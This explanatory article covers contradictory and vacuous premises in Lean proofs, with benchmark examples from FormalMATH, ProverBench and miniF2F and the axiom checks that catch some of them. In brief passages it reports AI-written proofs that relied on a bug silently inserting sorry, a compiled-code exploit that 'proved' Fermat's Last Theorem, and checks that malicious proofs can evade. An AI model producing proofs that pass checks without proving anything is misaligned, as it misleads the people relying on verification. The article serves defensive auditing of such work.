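# Contradictory and Unsatisfiable Premises in Machine-Checked Proofs

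## What a proof checker certifies when the premises contradict each other

A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language precise enough for a computer program to verify every step. People write such proofs in proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, and AI developers increasingly train their models to write them in Lean. Mathematicians use proof assistants to rule out gaps in long arguments, and engineers use them to show that software meets its specification. In both cases, the check establishes that the conclusion holds if the premises do. It does not establish that the premises are true, or even that they can all be true together. When they contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them, and the checker accepts a proof that carries no information about its subject.

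Contradictory premises have become a practical worry because AI systems now write many of the formal statements, translating them from ordinary mathematical text in a process called autoformalization. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) lists contradictory hypotheses among the errors that such a system can introduce while still producing a provable statement.

### A formal statement, its proof and the kernel

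A formal statement is a theorem in the language of a proof assistant. It consists of premises and a conclusion. Here is a short one in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem chain (x y z : Nat)
    (h1 : x < y)
    (h2 : y < z) :
    x < z :=
  Nat.lt_trans h1 h2
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces three arbitrary natural numbers. The next two lines are hypotheses. `h1` labels an assumed proof that x is less than y, and `h2` labels an assumed proof that y is less than z. The colon after the second hypothesis separates the assumptions from the conclusion, which is x < z. Everything before `:=` is the statement, and the last line is the proof. `Nat.lt_trans` is a library theorem that joins two inequalities into one. The proof applies it to `h1` and `h2`, much as one applies a function to two arguments.

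*Theorem Proving in Lean 4* explains that Lean treats a proposition as a type of data and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if p then q" is literally a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. Lean therefore checks a proof by checking that an expression has the right type.

Most real proofs are less tidy than this because people write them with tactics, commands that search for a proof or assemble one piece by piece. But each tactic has to output an expression like the one above, and a small program called the kernel checks that expression. According to the Lean Language Reference, the kernel does nothing else, so a bug in a tactic does not endanger the soundness of the system. *What is the kernel?* points out that the kernel is also small enough for outsiders to write their own version and recheck exported proofs. The search for a proof can therefore be arbitrarily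 unreliable, whether a person or an AI model does it.

A premise is anything a proof may use without proving it. `h1` and `h2` are hypotheses, which are premises of a single theorem, and anyone who applies the theorem has to prove them. An axiom is a premise declared for a whole file or library, and nobody has to prove it.

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, explains that when the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. It treats the meaning of the statement as a separate question. For the same reason, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) draw a "trust boundary" at the kernel in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*. The translation from ordinary mathematics into Lean falls outside that boundary, as does any judgment about whether the hypotheses are consistent.

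### Why everything follows from a contradiction

If the premises contain a contradiction, such as both P and not-P, then any proposition Q follows from them. Logicians call this rule explosion.

1. P holds, because it is a premise.
2. So "P or Q" holds. An "or" statement needs only one true side, and P is true.
3. Not-P holds, because it is also a premise.
4. So Q holds. One side of "P or Q" must be true, and not-P rules out P.

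The argument works for any Q, so the same four steps prove not-Q, or that 2 + 2 = 5. William of Soissons discovered the argument in the twelfth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic*. Explosion fails in some logics but holds in Lean's.

In Lean the rule takes one line. Lean has a proposition called False, which has no proof, and defines not-P as "if P then False". A proof of not-P is therefore a function that turns a proof of P into a proof of False.

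```
theorem explosion (P Q : Prop)
    (h : P) (hn : ¬P) : Q :=
  False.elim (hn h)
```

Applying `hn` to `h` gives a proof of False, and `False.elim` turns a proof of False into a proof of any conclusion Q. The definition of False in the Lean Language Reference's *Truth* justifies `False.elim`. Lean defines False by listing the ways to construct a proof of it, and the list is empty. Deriving Q from False requires deriving Q for each item on the list, so there is nothing to derive when the list has no items.

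The longer proof through "P or Q" relies on the same rule. In Lean, step 4 splits into two cases. If Q holds, the goal is proved. If P holds, it contradicts not-P, and `False.elim` closes the case.

Now put a single wrong letter into the first theorem, so that `h2` reads y < x instead of y < z:

```
theorem chain_typo (x y z : Nat)
    (h1 : x < y)
    (h2 : y < x) :
    x < z :=
  False.elim (Nat.lt_irrefl x (Nat.lt_trans h1 h2))
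```

Joining the two hypotheses gives x < x. The library theorem `Nat.lt_irrefl` derives False from this, and `False.elim` derives x < z from False. The hypotheses no longer mention z, yet the theorem concludes that x < z for every z. The same proof would work for z < x or x = 1000. The kernel correctly accepts `chain_typo`, just as it accepts `chain`.

### Vacuous truth

It is right because `chain_typo` is true. In mathematics, "if H then C" is false only when H is true and C is false, so whenever H is false, the implication is true whatever C is.

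General statements depend on the convention that an implication is true whenever its hypothesis is false. For example, "for every natural number n, if n > 2 then n² > 3" is true, so it must hold for n = 2, where the hypothesis is false and the conclusion is true, and for n = 1, where both are false. If either instance counted as false, the general statement would be false too.

A theorem is vacuous if it is true only because its hypotheses can never all hold. For example, a theorem might assume both x < y and y < x. Its proof can be correct, but nobody can ever use the theorem, because no actual numbers satisfy both hypotheses. Hypotheses that are false in only a few instances do no harm.

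Contradictions are often harder to spot than this one. Mei and Douglas used AI agents to formalize part of the NIST Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard reference on special functions. Their checks include a back-translation, in which one model renders the Lean statement in English and another compares the result with the source. For entry 7.13.5, which concerns zeros of the Fresnel integrals, the Lean statement passed as faithful to the source. A review of the proof then showed that one hypothesis about the completeness of the list of zeros and another about their ordering could not both hold, so the statement holds only vacuously.

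### Axioms, hypotheses and preconditions

How much damage a contradiction does depends on where it sits.

If a file's axioms contain a contradiction, every statement can be proved along with its negation, both in that file and in every file that imports it. The Lean textbook demonstrates this by declaring False as an axiom and then proving that 1 = 0. Since axioms don't have to be proved, later work may never reveal the contradiction.

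A contradiction among the hypotheses of one theorem affects only that theorem. This mattered in a recent proof about positive quaternionic Kähler manifolds, a family of curved spaces. The LeBrun–Salamon conjecture asserts that the complete, connected ones all belong, up to scale, to a known list called the Wolf spaces. Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues (2026), in *The LeBrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimensions up to 56*, backed their proof with about 240,000 lines of Lean. Lean's mathematical library lacks much of the geometry they needed, so they assumed up to 17 results from the literature without proving them. They required these to enter as hypotheses of the final theorem, never as axioms. If one of them is false as formalized, the final theorem is vacuous but the rest of the development still stands, whereas a false axiom could have made all of it worthless.

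Daura Serrano and colleagues call vacuity the most important failure that successful compilation cannot exclude. They say it could happen if the Lean version of a result from the literature is false, or if the definitions of the geometric objects are impossible to satisfy, in which case the theorem would apply to no space. An earlier version relied on 48 results from the literature, and an AI agent that spent several hours attacking them found that two were wrong. One was a bad translation, and the other correctly translated a published claim that was itself wrong.

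The same problem can occur in program verification. A precondition is a condition that must hold before a piece of code runs, and the code's proof may assume it. Suppose a routine looks up entry i of a table, where i is a natural number, and its author writes the precondition as i < 0 instead of 0 < i. No natural number is below zero, so the precondition permits no input, and a verifier will accept any claim about the routine's result. If the verifier also checks the code that calls the routine, the mistake will show up there because no caller can meet the precondition. But unverified code can still call the routine, which then runs without any guarantee.

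### Vacuous, trivially true, or too weak

A checked theorem can also be unsatisfactory even if its hypotheses are consistent. A search for contradictions will not find these faults, so it helps to treat them separately.

Sometimes the conclusion is trivially true. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate problems. The textbook exercise is to prove that any group of order 312 has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. The Lean version doesn't require p to be prime or to divide 312, only to be a natural number, so p = 1 works. The hypothesis is satisfiable, since groups of order 312 exist. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems, screens AI-written statements for similar defects, such as a conclusion that is simply `True`, or a claim that some x exists with no condition on x. It calls these "vacuous" as well,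 although the fault is in the conclusion and the hypotheses may be satisfiable.

A theorem may instead have real content, but less than its author intended. Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and for the cases where equality holds. A widely used Lean version in miniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems, states the inequality but omits the equality cases. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) lists the usual ways such statements became too easy: omitted parts, simplified goals, wrong types and extra helpful assumptions.

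Each added hypothesis weakens a theorem by narrowing the set of cases it covers, and the theorem becomes vacuous when no cases remain. For example, restricting a claim about all real numbers to the non-negative ones weakens it, and restricting it to numbers that are both negative and positive makes it vacuous.

Vacuity is also far from the most common flaw in formal statements. *ProofPatch* (2026), a tool for reviewing Lean statements, looks for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses. On a set of statements already labeled as faithful or unfaithful, these checks flagged 47, two of them wrongly. Counterexamples accounted for 41 of the flags and contradictory hypotheses for the other six. But the tool's probes caught only 5 to 8% of the unfaithful statements. The rest were true and consistent but didn't express the intended claim, because of a misplaced quantifier, for example, or an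 unintended domain, and could be caught only by comparing them with the original text.

### When the contradiction is the point

Mathematicians derive contradictions on purpose all the time, so explosion in a proof is not itself a sign of trouble.

A proof by contradiction shows that C follows from hypotheses H by also assuming not-C and deriving False. The enlarged set of premises is meant to be contradictory, and not-C does not appear in the finished theorem. A reviewer needs to know whether the derivation of False needed not-C. If it did, the proof is an ordinary one, but if H alone was enough, then H is contradictory and the theorem is vacuous.

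Contradictory premises can also be confined to one branch of a function. In an example from the Lean Language Reference, a function tests whether a number is below 11, above 13, odd, or different from 12, and returns 12's label only when every test fails. Only 12 fails the first three tests, so the branch for "different from 12" can never run, and the programmer fills it with `False.elim`. The function as a whole still accepts every natural number.

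Some theorems have False as their conclusion. In Lean, "No rational number squares to 2" becomes a theorem with a rational number q, the hypothesis q² = 2 and the conclusion False. Its hypotheses should be unsatisfiable, because that is what the theorem states. An automatic check for contradictory hypotheses will correctly flag the theorem, but the flag doesn't indicate a mistake. Such a theorem can still be faulty if the contradiction doesn't depend on the hypothesis it is meant to refute. For example, if q > 3 and q < 1 were also hypotheses, False would follow from them without any use of q² = 2. A check for this fault should test whether the remaining hypotheses can all hold together once the one being refuted is removed.

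A vacuous theorem can still be essential to a proof. The paper by Daura Serrano and colleagues contains a theorem that assumes M is a counterexample to the LeBrun–Salamon conjecture, of the smallest possible dimension. It concludes that the symmetry group of M has rank at most one, and therefore dimension at most three. If the conjecture is true, no such M exists and the theorem is vacuous. The rest of the paper shows that, in the dimensions it covers, the symmetry group always has dimension greater than three. These results contradict each other, so there is no counterexample in those dimensions.

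### Consistent and satisfiable

"Consistent" and "satisfiable" have slightly different meanings. Premises are consistent if no proof derives False from them, and satisfiable if some assignment of objects makes them all true together. The hypotheses of `chain` are satisfiable because x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3 make them all true.

Satisfiable premises are consistent. If the premises are all true of some objects, everything derived from them is also true of those objects, because the rules of logic lead from truths only to truths. False is never true, so it cannot be derived. One example of objects that satisfy the premises is therefore enough to show that no contradiction follows from them.

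Unsatisfiable premises do not always lead to a provable contradiction. They do in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some", because Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that consistent premises are true in some structure, though perhaps a strange one. But a Lean theorem is usually about particular objects, such as the ordinary natural numbers. If Lean's logic is consistent, Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some equations have no solution in natural numbers although Lean cannot prove it. A theorem that assumes certain numbers solve such an equation would be vacuous, but no search for a contradiction would reveal this.

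Such equations are unusual. Much more often, nobody has either derived False from the premises or found an example that satisfies them, as with the Lean version of the LeBrun–Salamon proof. The Wolf spaces would satisfy its geometric hypotheses, but Daura Serrano and colleagues avoided the work of constructing them in Lean, and they describe their evidence against vacuity as indirect.

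## How contradictory hypotheses get into a formal statement

Contradictory hypotheses usually get into a theorem by accident, because the conventions of ordinary mathematical writing differ from Lean's. A textbook author counts from 1, while counting in Lean starts at 0. The author ignores division by zero, but 1/0 has a value in Lean. The author also trusts readers to know which objects a condition is about, whereas in Lean the condition applies to everything in the stated type.

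### A sequence that needs 0 to equal 1

*FormalMATH* (2025) is a benchmark of 5,560 Lean statements, from high-school competition problems to undergraduate mathematics. Several language models compared each statement with its source, and Olympiad-level experts then reviewed it. One statement that passed is `algebra_56552`. The original problem is about a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … with the property that, for every positive integer n, the terms a_d over all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ. Here is the Lean statement, followed by a proof:

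```
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n := by
  have h := ha 0
  simp at h
```

The last two lines are the whole proof, and they have nothing to do with divisibility.

1. `ha 0` applies the hypothesis to n = 0, which Lean counts as a natural number. The terms a_d over the divisors of 0 must therefore add up to 2⁰.
2. The library's set of divisors of 0 is empty, so the sum has no terms and equals 0.
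3. 2⁰ is 1, so the hypothesis gives 0 = 1. Lean's simplifier, `simp`, reduces this to False and closes the goal.

The second step depends on a definition in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. According to its documentation, `Nat.divisors 0` is empty by convention because the set must be finite and 0 has infinitely many divisors. The library theorem `Nat.mem_divisors` confirms this by showing that n belongs to the divisors of m exactly when n divides m and m is not 0.

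Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace the fault to the missing condition that n is positive. The repaired hypothesis is:

```
(ha : ∀ n, 0 < n → ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n)
```

A sequence with this property exists. Let aₙ be the number of binary strings of length n that are not a shorter string repeated. The first four terms are 2, 2, 6 and 12. Each of the 2ⁿ binary strings of length n consists of exactly one such block, repeated one or more times, and the block's length divides n. The terms a_d, over all divisors d of n, therefore sum to 2ⁿ, as required.

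But repairing the hypothesis alone makes the theorem false. The repaired hypothesis doesn't restrict a₀, but the conclusion still requires 0 to divide a₀. Zero divides only itself, so any sequence that satisfies the repaired hypothesis and has a₀ = 1 is a counterexample. The conclusion also needs the condition 0 < n, making it `∀ n, 0 < n → n ∣ a n`.

A problem about periodic words in another benchmark, CombiBench, was also contradictory because its Lean version did not exclude zero. It required that no number below N be a period of the word, but 0 is a period of every word.

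### Default values

A Lean function has to return a value for every input of its type. Mathlib therefore gives many undefined expressions a default value, usually 0. This lets users write a fraction without proving that its denominator isn't zero. The conditions appear in the library's theorems instead, so the theorem that x/x = 1 requires x ≠ 0.

The convention doesn't make Lean unsound, but it causes trouble when someone copies a familiar rule into a hypothesis and leaves out its unstated condition. Each hypothesis below looks reasonable and is contradictory:

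| Lean's convention | Hypothesis | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| x / 0 = 0 | `∀ x : ℝ, x / x = 1` | x = 0 gives 0 = 1 |
| n % 0 = n (remainder) | `∀ n m : ℕ, n % m < m` | m = 0 gives n < 0 |
| 2 − 3 = 0 in ℕ | `∀ n : ℕ, s (n - 1) < s n` | n = 0 gives s 0 < s 0 |
| √x = 0 for negative x | `∀ x : ℝ, √x ^ 2 = x` | x = −1 gives 0 = −1 |
| log 0 = 0 | `∀ x : ℝ, exp (log x) = x` | x = 0 gives 1 = 0 |
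| 1 / 2 = 0 in ℕ | `∀ n : ℕ, 2 * (n / 2) = n` | n = 1 gives 0 = 1 |

The last row is about rounding. Division of natural numbers rounds down, so an exponent written as 1/4 can silently become 0, as it did in a miniF2F problem about the fourth root of 11. Square roots can cause a similar problem, because Lean has one for real numbers and another, `Nat.sqrt`, that rounds down to a natural number. In *DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, 2024), an online discussion of an AI prover, Kim Morrison pointed out a statement that used the wrong one. With `Nat.sqrt`, even the hypothesis that the square root of 2 squares to 2 is contradictory, since it gives 1 = 2.

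Lean users collected more of these traps in *Documenting lean pitfalls* (Voss, 2025). One of the least obvious involves the supremum, or least upper bound. The supremum of all real numbers below −3 is −3, but the Lean expression `⨆ (x : ℝ) (_ : x < -3), x` equals 0. The expression is two nested suprema, the outer one over all real x and the inner one over all proofs that x < −3. When x is 5, there are no such proofs, and Lean defines the supremum of the empty set of reals to be 0. The outer supremum is therefore taken over the numbers below −3 together with 0, which gives 0. A hypothesis that sets this expression equal to −3 implies 0 = −3.

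Rewording a hypothesis often avoids the problem. In the same discussion, Terence Tao suggested replacing a claim about every n ≥ 1 with a claim about n + 1 for every n. The third row of the table then becomes `∀ n, s n < s (n + 1)`, which contains no subtraction and holds for any increasing sequence.

Joseph Myers described a more general rule for functions with restricted domains in *ProverBench* (Rute, 2025), an online discussion of a benchmark of that name. Myers adds a hypothesis that the input lies in the domain when such a function appears in a hypothesis, and adds the domain condition to what the solver must prove when it appears in a conclusion. Both additions are optional where the condition is obvious.

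The position of the added condition matters. `∀ x : ℝ, x ≠ 0 → x / x = 1` is correct, but adding `∀ x : ℝ, x ≠ 0` as a separate hypothesis only introduces another contradiction, because zero is a real number.

### A condition meant for one object

That misplaced condition is an example of a wider problem, in which a condition meant for one object ends up applying to all of them. The ProverBench benchmark, which came out with the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2, has a problem about a linear function T from pairs of integers to integers. Given that T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5, the task is to prove that T(x, y) = 3x − 5y. The Lean version begins:

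```
variable (T : ℤ × ℤ →+ ℤ)

axiom T10 : T (1, 0) = 3
axiom T01 : T (0, 1) = -5
```

The arrow `→+` means that T preserves addition. The `variable` line adds T as a parameter to every later declaration that mentions it, although it looks as if it fixes one function T for the rest of the file. So `T10` means that every addition-preserving function sends (1, 0) to 3. The function that sends everything to 0 preserves addition, so `T10` implies 0 = 3. In Rute's thread, Alex Meiburg spotted the fault and Eric Wieser derived False in one line, `cases T10 0`, where `0` is the zero function.

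Moving both equations into the theorem as hypotheses about its own T fixes the problem. The hypotheses are then satisfiable, because the function 3x − 5y meets both.

The same mistake can easily occur in calculus problems. The "+ C" after an indefinite integral stands for some unspecified constant. If an axiom instead makes a particular number equal to F(x) + C for every C, then taking C = 0 and C = 1 gives the contradiction F(x) = F(x) + 1.

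### Shifted indices

Mathematicians usually number a list from 1 to n. Lean's type `Fin n` contains the n numbers from 0 to n − 1. Suppose a problem describes five numbers a₁, …, a₅ with i · aᵢ = 1 for each i. A direct translation is:

```
(a : Fin 5 → ℝ)
(h : ∀ i : Fin 5, (i.val : ℝ) * a i = 1)
```

At i = 0 the hypothesis gives 0 = 1. Writing `i.val + 1` in place of `i.val` repairs it.

Arithmetic in `Fin n` also wraps around, so 4 + 1 is 0 in `Fin 5`. Someone who wants an increasing list might write `∀ i : Fin 5, a i < a (i + 1)`. At i = 4, this requires the last entry to be smaller than the first, and chaining all five inequalities gives `a 0 < a 0`.

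Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a related error in an inequality about positive numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ. The source defines aₙ₊₁ as a₁ so that a formula can wrap around the list. The Lean version requires a list of n + 1 entries to be strictly increasing and its last entry to equal its first. These hypotheses contradict each other for any n ≥ 1. When n = 0, the list has a single entry and the hypotheses can hold, so a check that found this one example would miss the error. The ordering should apply only to the first n entries.

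### Empty types

Declaring a variable also assumes that its type has at least one member. `Set.Ioo a b` is Lean's notation for the real numbers strictly between a and b. If a translator swaps the endpoints and declares `x : Set.Ioo (1 : ℝ) 0`, then x comes with proofs that 1 < x and x < 0. Together they give 1 < 0, and False follows. The contradiction is in the type of x, so a reader who looks only at the labeled hypotheses will miss it. A variable of type `Fin 0` causes the same problem, since no natural number is below 0.

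A hypothesis about sets can also be contradictory because it includes the empty set. For example, every nonempty set of natural numbers has a least element. If the Lean hypothesis leaves out "nonempty", it requires the empty set to have a least element, which is impossible because the empty set has no elements.

A hypothesis about every member of an empty type has the opposite effect. It is automatically true and rules nothing out, so the theorem may be false because it lacks a condition its author thought it had.

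### Variables that Lean declares silently

Lean can fill in some declarations that an author leaves out. *Additional Conveniences*, a chapter of Lean's official documentation, shows a function on lists that mentions the element type α without declaring it, and Lean adds α as a parameter. This saves typing, but if an AI translator misspells a name or forgets to declare it, Lean may treat the name as a new variable and still compile the file.

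A ProverBench problem asks for a proof that 4kxy − 1 never divides xᵐ + yⁿ when all the letters are positive integers. Its Lean version assumes that some z equals xᵐ + yⁿ and concludes that 4kxy − 1 does not divide z. But the first z exists only inside the hypothesis, so Lean adds another z for the conclusion, unrelated to the sum. Niels Voss refuted the statement by setting x, y, k, m and n to 1. Then 4kxy − 1 is 3, which does not divide the sum, 2, but does divide the new z if z is 3.

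A silently declared variable in a theorem is more likely to make it false than vacuous. The extra freedom makes the hypotheses easier to satisfy, since the value the author had in mind is still available. In an axiom the effect is reversed, because the axiom then holds for every value of the variable. Suppose a file defines a sequence `s` of natural numbers and its author wants to assume that some number M bounds it, but never declares M:

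```
axiom s_bounded (n : ℕ) : s n < M
```

Lean reads this as a claim about every M. Taking M = 0 gives s n < 0, which is impossible.

Sometimes the mistake is harmless. Meiburg found a ProverBench theorem about the derivative of eˣ at x = e in which `e` was an undeclared variable. The theorem is still true because the formula holds at every real number.

The line `set_option autoImplicit false` makes any undeclared name an error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend it for all benchmark files.

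### Contradictions already in the source

Some problems are contradictory before anyone translates them. One in the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues asks for quadratic polynomials f(x) = ax² + bx + c, where a, b and c are positive integers. It also requires primes p < q with f(p) = f(q) = 17 and f(p + q) = 47. Subtracting f(q) from f(p) gives

(p − q)(a(p + q) + b) = 0.

Since p and q differ, b must equal −a(p + q), which is negative, so no such polynomial exists. The problem seems to have one condition too many. If b may be negative, 5x² − 25x + 47 works with p = 2 and q = 3.

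A faithful translation preserves this contradiction, so someone has to check the mathematics as well as compare the Lean statement with the original. Whether the theorem is vacuous depends on where the translator puts the contradictory conditions. Here, the conditions define a set inside the conclusion, which states that the product over that set leaves remainder 71 when divided by 100. The set is empty and Lean defines an empty product as 1, so the theorem is false. If the translator had made the conditions hypotheses instead, the theorem would have been vacuously true.

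### Why type-checking misses all of this

Type-checking verifies that each expression fits the place where it appears. Lean's own example of a type error is adding a natural number to a function. None of the faults above is a type error. `Nat.divisors 0` is a finite set of natural numbers, and 1/0 is a real number. Default values exist so that such expressions have the right type.

Lean also doesn't require that a theorem's hypotheses can all be true. A theorem is a function that takes proofs of its hypotheses as input, so if they can't all be true, nobody can call the function, but Lean still allows it. Lean couldn't reject every such theorem, because no algorithm can decide for every set of hypotheses whether they contradict each other.

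Benchmark statements also usually come with a placeholder instead of a proof. *Lean-GAP* points out that formalizing a statement without proving it removes one way to discover a mismatch.

In the *Lean-GAP* experiments, Lean's error messages appear to have helped much more with compiling than with getting the meaning right. GPT-5, with one attempt at each of 1,966 algebra exercises, produced at least one statement that compiled for 44.1% of them. Codex, an OpenAI coding agent built on GPT-5, could retry using the error messages and reached 95.5%. Another language model, used to judge meaning, rated 51.2% of Codex's files faithful, compared with 45.1% for GPT-5 alone, and labeled 4.6% vacuous, compared with 2.2%. The vacuous label also covers trivial conclusions, and nobody calibrated the judge against experts, so the percentages are rough.

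### Why the statement is more often false

One counterexample makes a theorem false, whereas a theorem is vacuous only if its hypotheses fail in every case. The same fault can make a theorem false or vacuous, depending on where it occurs in the statement.

One exercise defines P = t² − 12t + 180 for whole numbers t from 1 to 6 and asks when P = 160, which happens at t = 2. The Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. Since t² is less than 12t throughout this range, `t^2 - 12*t` is always 0 and P is always 180. The theorem states that P = 160 if and only if t = 2, which is false at t = 2. If it had instead assumed P = 160 and concluded t = 2, it would have been vacuously true, because its hypotheses would imply 180 = 160.

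Truncated subtraction also introduced an error into a *FormalMATH* statement about two sets of numbers. Its conclusion is that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, with a and b positive. With ordinary subtraction, 2 has both forms, taking a = 1 and b = 3. In Lean's natural numbers, b² − 4b + 5 is never below 5, so the conclusion fails at 2. Jason Rute pointed this out in *FormalMATH Benchmarking Formal Mathematical Reasoning of LLM* (Yu, 2025), a discussion of the benchmark's release. In the same discussion, Myers asked whether the human reviewers had a checklist that included errors of this kind.

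The available counts also suggest that false statements are more common than vacuous ones. *ProofPatch*'s checks found far more counterexamples than contradictory hypotheses, though counterexamples may be easier to find. Ammanamanchi and colleagues selected 20 statements with mechanically proven defects and corrected them by hand. All 20 originals were unprovable, so none was vacuous, but this wasn't a random sample.

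Hypotheses that begin with "for all" deserve the closest reading, because a single bad instance makes the hypothesis false. The one about divisor sums in `algebra_56552` is false only because it fails at n = 0. A reader can catch many of these errors by trying a few awkward values, such as 0, 1, a negative number, the empty set, and the first and last index of a list.

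## Checking the axioms and bundled assumptions a proof rests on

Reading a theorem's statement closely can reveal a bad hypothesis but not a bad axiom, because axioms don't appear in the statement. A proof can use any axiom from its own file or an imported file. Lean tracks which axioms each proof uses, but someone has to check that list for bad ones.

Often nobody has checked the axioms and bundled assumptions a proof rests on. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, argues that AI-written Lean code needs several tests before it counts as evidence, and that nobody had yet run them systematically on these papers.

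The Lean Language Reference describes four checks of increasing strength:

| Check | Catches | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The file compiles without errors or warnings | Gaps in this proof | Gaps in the theorems it cites, and false axioms |
| Axiom report (`#print axioms`) | Unfinished proofs and added axioms anywhere behind the theorem | Theorems that never went through the kernel |
| Replaying the stored proofs (`lean4checker`) | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | Code that changes what the statement means |
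| Comparison with a trusted statement (`comparator`) | Altered statements and malicious code | A bug that all the kernels share |

All four can miss a contradiction among the theorem's own hypotheses.

### The axiom report

To list the axioms behind a theorem named `my_theorem`, write this line after it:

```
#print axioms my_theorem
```

The list covers the proof itself, the theorems it cites, the theorems those cite, and so on. *Did you prove it?*, a checklist from the Lean community, allows at most three names on it:

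- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` makes objects equal after someone has chosen to identify them, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice` picks a member of any nonempty type, without specifying which one. Lean's proof that every proposition is either true or false uses it.

Most ordinary mathematics in Lean depends on these three axioms. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's official documentation describes them as known to be consistent. Any other axiom that a proof depends on needs an explanation.

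`sorryAx` in a theorem's axiom report indicates an unfinished proof. Lean users write `sorry` where a proof is missing, and Lean accepts the theorem with a warning. To do this, it uses `sorryAx`, an axiom that supplies a proof of any proposition, including False. The warning appears only at the theorem that contains the `sorry`. If a second theorem cites the first, the editor shows the usual blue check marks beside it, although its proof is also incomplete. The second theorem's axiom report still includes `sorryAx`.

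In older versions of Lean, the command `apply?`, which searches the library for a useful theorem, could insert a `sorry` without warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three published proofs by the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug, and that Lean had never sent the theorems to the kernel. Niels Voss later wrote in the online discussion *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) that an axiom report would have exposed the problem.

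An axiom name containing `_native` means that the proof relies on compiled code. The kernel can do calculations itself, but slowly, so some tactics run a compiled program instead and record its answer as an axiom. If the compiled program is wrong, the axiom can be false. The security company Trail of Bits used such an error to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, whereas Anthropic's genuine formalization takes 13 million. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that, for a one-byte piece of text taken at an enormously high position, Lean's definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The two answers imply that a nonempty string is empty, and Fermat's theorem follows by explosion. The blue check marks appeared as usual, but the axiom report listed `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1` in addition to the three standard axioms.

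Any remaining name belongs to an axiom that somebody declared, and a reader has to judge whether that axiom is true. Jason Rute, who started the discussion about standards, accepts that an author may need to assume an earlier result that is too hard to formalize. But Rute thinks every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

An axiom report with only standard names is no evidence that the hypotheses are consistent. Pechersky (2022) demonstrated this with a theorem that assumes 1 = 2 and concludes 3 = 4. In current Lean it reads:

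```
theorem foo (h : 1 = 2) : 3 = 4 :=
  absurd h (by decide)
```

`by decide` proves that 1 is not 2, and `absurd` combines this with `h` to prove the conclusion. Pechersky's axiom report was empty because `h` is a hypothesis and the report covers only axioms. The vacuous theorem about divisor sums, `algebra_56552`, passes the check for the same reason.

### Why a false axiom does more damage

The ProverBench file about the function T shows the difference between an axiom and a hypothesis. Its axiom `T10`, T(1, 0) = 3, applies to every addition-preserving T, so the zero function, which sends every pair to 0, is a counterexample.

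The theorem in the file concludes that T(x, y) = 3x − 5y for all integers x and y. Suppose someone applies it to the zero function. With T(1, 0) = 3 as an axiom, Lean requires no further proof and returns the false result that 0 = 3x − 5y for all x and y. If T(1, 0) = 3 were a hypothesis of the theorem instead, the user would first have to prove that the zero function sends (1, 0) to 3. No such proof exists, so the misuse would fail immediately.

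Later proofs can use `T10` even if their theorems have nothing to do with T, but the axiom report shows which theorems depend on it. If `T10` is missing from a theorem's list, the proof doesn't use that axiom, even if the theorem is in the same file.

In the discussion that Rute began, Alex Meiburg estimated that roughly a third of ProverBench's 325 problems use axioms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues counted 199 axiom findings in the benchmark, which fits that estimate, since a single file can declare several. Neither figure shows how many of the axioms are false, because the checker flags every added axiom that states a proposition. Thomas Zhu noticed that some come from exercises with several parts. The result of part (a) becomes an axiom in the file for part (b), which is harmless if the result is true and its Lean version is correct. Sabbir Rahman pointed out that a hypothesis would have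 served the same purpose.

An axiom can also look reasonable and still contradict the standard three. Lean's documentation gives an example from the theory of programming languages. Suppose f is a function that turns lists into lists and works for every type of element, as a function that reverses lists does. It seems that f can't depend on what the elements are. So if g is a function that replaces each element with another, applying g and then f should give the same result as applying f and then g. For some programming languages this is a theorem, but as an axiom in Lean it leads to a contradiction:

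1. `Classical.choice` makes it possible to define a function by cases on any proposition. Let f return the empty list if the elements are natural numbers, and otherwise return the list unchanged.
2. Lean has a type with a single value, written `()`. Let g replace `()` with 42, and start with the list `[()]`.
3. Applying g first gives `[42]`, a list of natural numbers, and f turns it into the empty list.
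4. Applying f first leaves `[()]` unchanged, and g turns it into `[42]`.
5. According to the axiom, the two results are equal, so the empty list equals `[42]`, which is false.

The axiom report for a proof that used this axiom would show its name, but finding the conflict takes a mathematical argument.

### Re-checking a proof from an untrusted source

Axiom reports work well for authors who make honest mistakes. The Lean Language Reference treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious and recommends stronger checks for them.

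A Lean file can run programs while it compiles, and these programs can interfere with Lean itself. In 2023 Jannis Limperg used such a program to create a proof of False that the axiom report did not detect, according to a history Voss compiled in the discussion about standards. Rute (2025) also warned that the axiom report is part of Lean's user interface and may have bugs.

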